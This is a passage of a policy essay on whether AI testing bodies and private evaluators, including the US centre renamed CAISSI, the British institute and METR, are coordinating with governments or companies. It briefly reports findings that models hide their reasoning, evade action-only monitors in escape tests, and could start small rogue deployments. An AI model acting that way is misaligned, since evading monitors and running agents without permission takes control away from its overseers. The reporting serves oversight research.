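On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord promising outside audits, and Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changed the government's vocabulary but not the legal definition of AI. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

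NIST complied thoroughly with the order. Its reports on AI had carried numbers beginning "NIST AI", but a NIST (2026) bulletin on 9 November announced a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report with a new kind of number. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) applies the new term to a workshop held in May, more than four months before the order. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance on measuring how much a model improves what its users can do.

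The order covered new documents, including the report on the workshop, which may explain why the workshop was relabelled even though the change looks eager. NIST also seems to have done only what it had to, since it would probably have changed more if it had been trying to impress the president. Older posts on its website still use "AI", and so does a research blog on the centre's main page. The November bulletin still uses the ordinary scientific term "machine learning" and says that its terminology is consistent with the research literature.

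The new wording makes government reports harder to interpret, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but it doesn't change any measurements. The centre's tasks are a more serious concern. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government and lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad among its tasks. The same staff are supposed to report on the dangers of that technology. They did not have to choose this conflict, because it is part of the centre's official mission.

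### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by the technology news site The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director.

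A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Both accounts are convenient, since the White House official blamed Commerce and the Commerce official presented a loss of control as an offer. If the invitation was genuine, Lutnick volunteered to share control of the centre. But he is a cabinet secretary, a political appointee with authority over the centre, so this doesn't show that its experts coordinated themselves.

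The Associated Press added on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version ABC News published, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former government officials who knew about the discussions and stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for current staff. Its headline says that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the story establishes only that they were asked to. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

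An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer. Congress could ask to see a written order from Kratsios to delay a report, but there might be no record if he only mentioned in a weekly meeting that the timing was awkward, and he might not even intend the remark as an instruction. Critics quoted in the story worried that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. They did not claim this had happened, and none of these reports identifies an altered test result.

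Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more standing and money, both of which it badly needs. The Associated Press puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British budget almost six times the centre's, probably because it also counts a government loan that raises the centre's funds to about $15 million this year.

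The centre's lack of influence was obvious in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. But Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence on it. Testers who work in the White House might be present for the next such decision, but they would also have more reason to consider how the people they hope to influence will react to a finding.

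### The framework nobody outside can read

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. The administration has not published the framework. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described undisclosed safety measures and companies' ideas for keeping their federal contracts, and reported that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September.

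The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

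There could be good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact score at which models are restricted could train a model to score just below it. But this risk wouldn't explain withholding the rules on who may see results, who can object to them and what happens to a company that declines to take part.

The secrecy also makes self-coordination almost impossible to identify. Suppose a company delays a model for two months after showing it to the government. Under a published 30-day framework, outsiders could see that the company had waited longer than required and ask why. Without the text, they can't tell whether it followed the framework, yielded to a private demand or tried to please the White House. Evaluators and the centre's own staff may likewise have to guess which findings the officials running the framework would welcome.

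### The British institute

Britain's testing body also began in 2023 inside a government department, without a statute of its own. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune, the government said the institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation. Reich thought at the time that the new name was mostly branding, but dropping those subjects was a real change.

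The government announced this change publicly, so the institute was following open instructions. Ministers may themselves have been trying to please Washington, since the renaming came days after a Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation and both Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. But the British government also had its own reasons for the change, because it wanted AI investment and cared about national security.

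The institute has continued to publish findings that AI companies might not like. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their visible reasoning reveals. In tests where the institute told models to escape weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Developers rely partly on visible reasoning to supervise their models, and the institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

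The report is good evidence that the institute can still publish bad news about the industry. It does not embarrass the British government, so it is weaker evidence of independence from that government. The institute would face a harder test if it found something that undermined a government policy, such as bias in a model that a ministry had just bought. Its narrower remit makes such a finding less likely.

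The British institute also shows that a testing body can be close to a national leader and still publish. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute has more influence across its government than the American centre has. The institute also had far more money than the centre and over three times the staff, and its government had not stopped its reports or removed a director after four days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their mid-2026 models lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, though the companies decide what to include.

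### Political tests in China

In China, the state writes its political requirements into the test for generative AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power and damage to the national image. An assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

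An assessor who fails a model for criticising the Communist Party is applying a written rule, so this isn't self-coordination. Foreign readers can also see the rule and discount the result. Developers could still over-comply, because nobody can say exactly what damages the national image, and a nervous developer might block every question about politics. The standard limits this by allowing the model to refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions, some of them about China's political system.

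An American test could become political in a less visible way if staff softened a conclusion after an informal conversation without changing the published method.

### How much is self-coordination?

The table sorts the main changes at the American centre and gives the evidence for each.

| Change | Classification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Partner scientists' terms, March 2025 | Partly ordered; possibly over-compliance | The agreement's wording and a broader presidential order |
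| First renaming, June 2025 | Ordered | Official statements |
| Removal of the director, April 2026 | Ordered | Press reports |
| Deletion of web section on agreements, May 2026 | Unknown | The missing section; no explanation |
| Halt to reports on models, June 2026 | Ordered | Unnamed sources, and no later reports devoted to American models |
| "Super Intelligence" and second renaming, autumn 2026 | Ordered | Presidential order and NIST documents |
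| Plan to move three officials, October 2026 | Directed by the White House, perhaps after Lutnick's invitation | One White House and one Commerce official, both unnamed |
| Informal reporting, November 2026 | Requested informally | Two unnamed former officials |

Most of this was direction from above. Only the deletion of "AI safety" in March 2025 may be self-coordination by the centre's parent agency, and even that could have followed an unpublished instruction. Calling the whole history self-coordination would unfairly blame the staff for decisions that the White House and the Commerce Department made. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because braver testers could not have overruled the halt to publication, but a statute might have made it harder to impose.

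But the sorting probably understates self-coordination, because when people correctly guess what is wanted, nobody has to give an order that a journalist could find. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that no altered results are known. Since June, outsiders have had no full reports on American models to compare with another laboratory's results, so an altered result would be very hard to detect.

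The orders may also have made future self-coordination more likely. The centre's staff have seen the White House dismiss a director within days, partly over his former employer, and stop their reports. Both events would raise an evaluator's estimate of the chance of retaliation in the earlier inequality. Two former officials thought that speaking openly could harm people still at the centre. Even if they are wrong, current staff who share this fear have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings before anyone in the White House asks them to.

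## Reports on private AI evaluators and standards bodies

An AI company can stop inviting a private evaluator to test its unreleased models, although no minister can dismiss the head of the evaluator. Most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it, so an evaluator without an invitation has to wait for the release and test what any customer can use.

### What an evaluator needs from a company

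METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The companies also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could have learned very little of this from public versions of the models.

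An evaluator also needs time, because a test that finds no problems is informative only if the testers had long enough to find them. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes an exercise in which one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In three days, the same person might have found one or none, and readers might have taken that as a good sign about Anthropic's monitoring.

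An evaluator needs a company's permission to publish anything it learns in confidence. It also needs the company to keep inviting it back, because its knowledge would otherwise soon be out of date. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and for at least one of them it used confidential information from an earlier review.

Money is a smaller constraint for METR, which is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR accepts free model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models.

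### The promises and the open letter

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies offered evaluators access similar to an employee's.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the association to which METR belongs, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), they asked for:

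- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors have;
- access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results;
- protection from coercion and retaliation;
- evaluators with different specialities and perspectives at each company.

The forum's members hope to do this work, so they have an interest in generous terms. Still, most of the conditions are sensible. Access to the board, for example, would let an evaluator bypass the managers whose product it was criticising. Protection from retaliation would do the most to prevent self-coordination, but it is the hardest to enforce, because a company doesn't have to explain why it didn't invite an evaluator back.

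### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

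In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) summarised both companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that newcomers need its approval for what they write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on entire reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

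The sources were anonymous and may have wanted better terms for evaluators. A company's opening position in a negotiation is also weaker evidence about it than the terms it finally accepts. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position. The Reuters story appeared five days later, so its publication didn't cause the change, though the reporters' questions may have contributed.

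The worry about trade secrets is reasonable. Evaluators and companies recruit from the same small pool of people, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. To show that AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator may have to describe how the company does that research. A person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

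The proposed precautions could weaken evaluations too. Employees may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching. A rule against working at two companies at once would leave an embedded team with a single host, giving that host more power over it. Both companies have since made agreements with METR, so if they adopted such a rule, it can't cover whole organisations.

### The terms of October and November

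Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, set out the terms for METR. Six METR staff received access close to an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) states that Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and that they can use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team can. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that it cannot veto what they publish.

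Anthropic compared the six METR staff it hosts to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates the METR staff's independence, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic invited the METR staff.

Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's offices on company hardware depends on it operationally, at least for that project, though METR could continue its other work if the arrangement ended.

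Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. One is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

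| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and new evaluators | Less than METR's | Review and approval of reports, at least at first |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | No approval of whole reports; can redact confidential information and request delays |

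Formally, METR and OpenAI's four assessors have most of the freedom to publish that the open letter asked for, and Anthropic's new evaluators do not. OpenAI's right to request a delay is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to work with OpenAI again may find it hard to refuse. A warning published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

### METR's criticism of its host

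Several of METR's reports embarrass Anthropic, which would be unlikely if Anthropic had captured METR or METR had coordinated itself with the company.

In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that other evidence, including its own tests, had persuaded it that the risk was very low.

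In November, METR criticised Anthropic again, over its public risk report from August. In that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read a private version, which made this claim less confidently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

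The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic had left its own doubts out of the public version. The difference may also have mattered under Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, so it wasn't conceding that METR had been right about July.

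Anthropic did not visibly punish METR for the May review. In August, METR staff began more than eleven weeks of work inside the company, with more access than they had expected. METR now has a reason to lower its estimate of the chance of retaliation, at least by Anthropic for this kind of criticism, and other evaluators can learn from METR's experience.

The November criticism is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so METR was telling Anthropic something its chief executive already believed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that the company is improving its models faster than it had admitted may even appeal to investors before a share sale. And in both reviews METR accepted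 that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may have been correct, but it means neither review tested what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Alongside its November review, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

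According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of tests grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

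The hidden evidence matters a great deal because the range is so wide. A reader who doubts that the answer is nearer 2 than 1.3 can't check the evidence that persuaded METR, and Brinsa reports that METR's own team was not unanimous. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

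Anthropic arguably kept Amodei's promise, which was about key findings. METR published its findings, but without much of the evidence for them. The assessment had also begun in August, two months before the new terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. A later report may show whether "narrow" redactions leave in more of the evidence.

The redactions don't show self-coordination at METR. A company that deletes a paragraph is controlling the report openly, and METR had the right to disclose the deletions and did so. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But outsiders can't check evidence they haven't seen, so a biased judgement about it would be hard to discover.

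Counting redactions would be a poor way to measure independence. Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it, and removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed no conclusions. Their review was relatively light, and they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team had seen many more secrets, so Anthropic had more to remove. An unused veto is also ambiguous because, as Friedrich's point about anticipated reactions suggests, writers who know that a company can block their work may avoid giving it a reason to do so.

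### Claims that METR left out

METR gave the most direct evidence of anticipation in a note to its report on the four companies. It wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

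This resembles self-coordination, since METR does not say that any company asked it to drop those claims. But the reasons it gives are also ordinary good practice, because a careful evaluator should leave out weak and marginal points. METR's account doesn't show whether it would have dropped a flattering claim with equally weak support. An outsider would need to compare the drafts with the final text to find out.

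In METR's favour, it disclosed these choices when nobody would otherwise have known about them. It also published an unwelcome main finding, that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It added that the agents could not make these very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

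Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Four companies stayed to the end, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth started and left after seeing an early draft.

### Questions nobody asked

Criticism and redactions concern only what an evaluator looked at, so they can't reveal a test that it never ran. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews during the autumn assessment and neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. It may not have needed access, since the question was how fast the company was progressing and the company had already measured the models. It may have lacked the time, or someone may have expected a refusal and decided not to risk goodwill by asking. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and there would at least be an email recording the refusal, but there is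 no such record when nobody makes the request.

The agreed scopes at OpenAI create a similar gap. For example, an assessor might agree to study whether the company can detect misbehaving agents, then notice that managers are overruling the detection team. This may fall outside the agreement, so the assessor may not look further. Its report could be accurate and still omit the company's most important problem. An honest assessor would leave the same gap as a timid one, so readers can't infer the assessor's motive from it.

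Several evaluators with separate agreements could cover more of these gaps, and the open letter called for a variety of evaluators. But if they learn from one another which requests annoy a company, they may all leave out the same question.

### Auditors before standards

The White House has set a timetable for the outside audits that AI companies promised in September, when they signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

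The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum their controls must meet. Until then, each company and its auditor have to define the auditor's job in their contract. A company that writes a narrow contract in December could later present it as normal practice, and the people drafting the standards might find it easier to copy existing contracts than to overturn them.

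But the gap is only one month, and an auditor could use it to learn how the company works, which took METR much longer at Anthropic. A contract could also require the auditor to apply the new standards as soon as they appear. The more lasting problem is that each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

The companies also have a political reason to choose their evaluators carefully. Some White House officials distrust the existing evaluators, so a company could hire a firm without those evaluators' connections because it expects officials to approve, even if nobody has asked it to.

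Talks among the companies about an industry standards body raise the question of who would define a good audit. An industry body could draw on unpublished knowledge, and it might move faster than a legislature. But its members would be writing the rules for their own audits, and they could make those audits easier to pass without weakening any rule on paper. For example, if the standard defined an independent auditor as one that holds no shares in the company it audits, an auditor that earned most of its income from that company would qualify.

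Outside experts on such a committee would also know that companies can ignore a voluntary standard, so they might propose only what they expect the companies to accept. Some of this is ordinary compromise, since a strict standard protects no one if companies don't adopt it. It becomes self-coordination when the experts drop a requirement they think is necessary without finding out whether the companies would accept it.

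Gaps in the science make these choices harder. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what anyone can measure. She points out that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report results from tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

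Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Anthropic's redactions therefore matter beyond a single report, because they keep evidence from the people who would have to write those standards. Without that evidence, a committee would have to base its rules on public information or trust members who work for the companies to describe the rest.

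## Warning signs and how reliable they are

Outsiders rarely see internal memos explaining why an institution changed its conduct, so they usually have to judge from visible signs, such as a shorter list of topics or a committee that has stopped arguing. The table lists eight such signs. Each also has innocent explanations, so the last column gives a comparison that would help distinguish them from capture.

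| Sign | Data that would show it | Earlier case | Innocent explanation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary changes before any instruction | Dated versions of documents, and the dates of orders | German professors' declarations, 1933 | The whole field is changing its terms | Similar bodies that don't depend on the same actor |
| Rules are stricter than the law requires | The body's rules beside the text of the law | IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers, 2019 | The law is unclear and penalties are high | Whether the body asks what the law requires, and relaxes its rule if it can |
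| Fewer reports or adverse findings | Tests run, reports published and problems found per test | CAISSI's halt in publishing, 2026 | Safer models or a budget cut | New tests of an old model; output on uncontroversial subjects |
| Whole topics disappear | Successive work plans, and proposals that staff withdrew | The British institute's work on bias, 2025 | A new mandate | Whether equally costly topics that offend nobody survive |
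| Results cluster just inside a limit | Individual readings rather than pass rates | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Developers aim for the limit | A back-check |
| Recorded dissent disappears | Votes, minutes and drafts | Soviet geneticists' recantations, 1948 | Easier decisions | Anonymous opinions on the same questions |
| Informal reporting lines | Calendars, call logs and emails | CAISSI and the White House, 2026 | Coordination in an emergency | Whether contacts increase without an outside event to explain them |
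| Growing reliance on one source of money or access | Accounts and access agreements | Columbia University's federal grants, 2025 | Few others will pay | Findings that affect that source against findings that don't |

### What one sign is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 testing bodies are captured, so a body picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of them. A certain sign appears in 60% of the captured bodies and 20% of the sound ones, which makes it three times as common among the captured. That is 60 captured bodies and 180 sound ones. If all you know about a body is that it shows this sign, the chance that it is captured is 60 in 240, or 25%.

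A second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first would appear in 36 of those 60 captured bodies and 36 of those 180 sound ones. A body with both signs would therefore have a 50% chance of being captured.

Warning signs that share a cause provide less evidence of capture together than independent signs would. For example, a budget cut could make an institute publish fewer reports and also drop a topic. If every institute with the first sign also had the second, seeing both would leave the chance of capture at 25%, the same as seeing the first alone.

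A critic can also check the whole list but report only the signs they found. With eight independent signs and the same frequencies, about half of all sound bodies would show at least two. A body that showed exactly two of the eight would have less than a 2% chance of being captured, because captured bodies would usually show more. Anyone who uses such a list should therefore also report the signs they looked for and didn't find.

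Nobody knows the real frequencies. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that no index even ranks US agencies by how captured they are. Attaching a percentage to a real institute would be a mistake, but the arithmetic shows that it matters how often a sign appears in institutions that haven't been captured.

### Changed words and dropped topics

The best recent evidence on vocabulary comes from American economists. In early 2025 the press reported that federal agencies were screening research documents using lists of words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". The lists didn't ban these words from working papers, which economists circulate before peer review. In *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer searched 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for flagged words in discussions of gender, race or the environment.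 After the lists appeared, the share of papers with such words fell by about 2.5 percentage points at universities that relied heavily on federal money, relative to other American universities.

The comparison is more convincing than a fall alone, because a general loss of interest in these subjects should have affected both groups. Papers from the less dependent American universities showed no change relative to British ones. The fall was also similar among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so cancelled grants probably don't explain it.

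But the result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Rohner and colleagues classified each economist by their own university instead of by the paper's whole team, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. A crude word count would have missed the effect, since words like "equity" and "bias" have ordinary technical meanings in economics.

Wording can also change because of an order. In March 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from grants that didn't support such activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked at continuing grants whose summaries had contained such terms. Within a year, 39.7% of the summaries had lost all of them, compared with 0.08% the year before.

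The edits also distorted government statistics, because NIH uses software that scans grant texts to count how much minority health research it funds. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, though the projects kept their funding. Xie and colleagues checked the summaries against records the edits had not touched, such as who had enrolled in clinical trials, but they still couldn't tell from the edited text whether the research itself had changed. Similarly, someone who notices that a testing institute has stopped using the word "bias" would need its test logs to find out whether it has stopped testing for bias.

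When researchers try to avoid controversy, the topics they drop are harder to notice than the words they drop. In 2003 members of Congress questioned the value of several NIH grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour, and a conservative lobbying group compiled a list of 157 researchers. NIH defended every grant and none lost its funding. Kempner later surveyed the researchers involved for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), and 82 replied. About half said they now removed controversial words from their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Seventeen percent reported dropping studies or not renewing them.

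Only half of the researchers replied, and those most affected by the controversy may have been the most likely to reply. Still, the survey revealed decisions that a reader of their published work would probably never have noticed, such as abandoning a proposal that may exist only on someone's computer. A changed title is easier to detect because it leaves two versions to compare.

Rules that go beyond the law are easier to document, as long as the researcher checks every relevant authority. Rohner and colleagues used a newspaper's tracker to find that 208 of 376 American universities had changed their diversity policies since 2023. Of those, 116 were in states that had passed no law restricting such policies. These universities were not necessarily over-complying, because after January 2025 they also faced federal orders and threats to their grants. IEEE is a clearer example because it asked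 the government what the rules required and then relaxed its ban.

### Missing reports and results near a limit

A fall in adverse findings could mean that AI models are becoming safer. An institute could check by giving its current testers a model that their predecessors tested two years ago. The old model hasn't become safer, so if the current testers have equally good tools but report far fewer problems, something about the testing has changed.

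When officials block a single report, their stated reason may be hard to assess. In April 2026 the US health department blocked a paper on how well COVID-19 vaccination prevented hospital stays among adults, which was due to appear in a government medical journal. A spokesman cited a dispute about the study's methodology, according to Fortune (2026). Flawed methodology would be a good reason to block a study, but the explanation would be less believable if the journal had published studies with the same method and nobody had objected until the results became politically awkward.

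CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* had earlier reported that political appointees were dictating what the journal covered and withholding studies on bird flu. If so, the missing reports are a sign of control from above rather than self-coordination among the scientists.

Results just inside a limit were the clearest sign of false reporting in Gujarat, but they would be less informative in AI testing. A developer can keep adjusting a model's safeguards until it barely passes, and then an honest evaluator would report a borderline pass. A second team that got the same result would clear the evaluator of false reporting. There are also too few results to reveal a pattern. If an institute tests ten models in a year and three of them finish just inside the limit, that could easily be chance.

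### Dissent, contacts and dependence

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has unusually good records of disagreement because its interest-rate committee votes at every meeting. A Mercatus Center paper found that dissenting votes per meeting were 45% lower in 2015–2019 than in 2010–2014, and 88% lower between 2020 and the time of writing. Members may have become more reluctant to disagree. But the Fed adopted new and controversial policies after the 2007–2009 recession, so one would expect more dissent than usual in 2010–2014.

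Recording dissent may discourage it. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that releasing transcripts of the Fed's monetary policy committee meetings would make members less candid. The committee compromised by releasing them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence that members did become less willing to voice disagreement. A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2017) carried the opposite view, that greater openness had not hurt the committee's deliberations. If an AI institute's staff stop dissenting soon after it starts publishing minutes, the publication is at least as likely to be the cause as pressure from a minister.

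Contact with officials is also an ambiguous warning sign. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them, and Bill Clinton for only 6. A president might call the Fed for advice during a recession, so the raw count doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore allowed for the state of the economy and also relied on historical evidence that Nixon had pressured the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. The two men met 34 times in the second half of 1971.

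The same method could work for a testing institute. A researcher would look for an increase in calls shortly before the institute delayed or softened a report, and check whether something else, such as a major cyberattack, explained the increase. This requires a log of calls. An archivist compiles a minute-by-minute log for presidents, but there may be no such log for the CAISSI officials who, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), were asked to report informally to a White House office.

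Formal changes are easier to find. For example, Graham (2026) reported in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the Environmental Protection Agency had replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside its Administrator's office.

Unlike the other signs, dependence on one funder or company gives a body a reason to align without showing that it has done so. In the economists' papers, flagged content declined more at universities where federal money made up a larger share of research spending. The total amount of federal money did not explain the decline. This suggests measuring a private evaluator's dependence by the share of its income that comes from its largest funder and the share of its work that needs one company's invitation.

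### When everything looks calm

Most of these signs appear while a body is changing and may fade once it has fully aligned. By then, the people who objected have left or given up, the new vocabulary has become normal, and officials don't need to call because the staff already know what is welcome. An investigator who arrives at that point may find the body calm and united, much like a sound institute whose members agree because the evidence is clear.

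An institution's current statements won't show whether its members agree independently or have aligned under pressure, so an investigator needs older records. A committee that has never disagreed much is less suspicious than one that split on a third of its decisions until a new minister arrived and has been unanimous since. The records have to begin before the pressure did, or the alignment will look normal.

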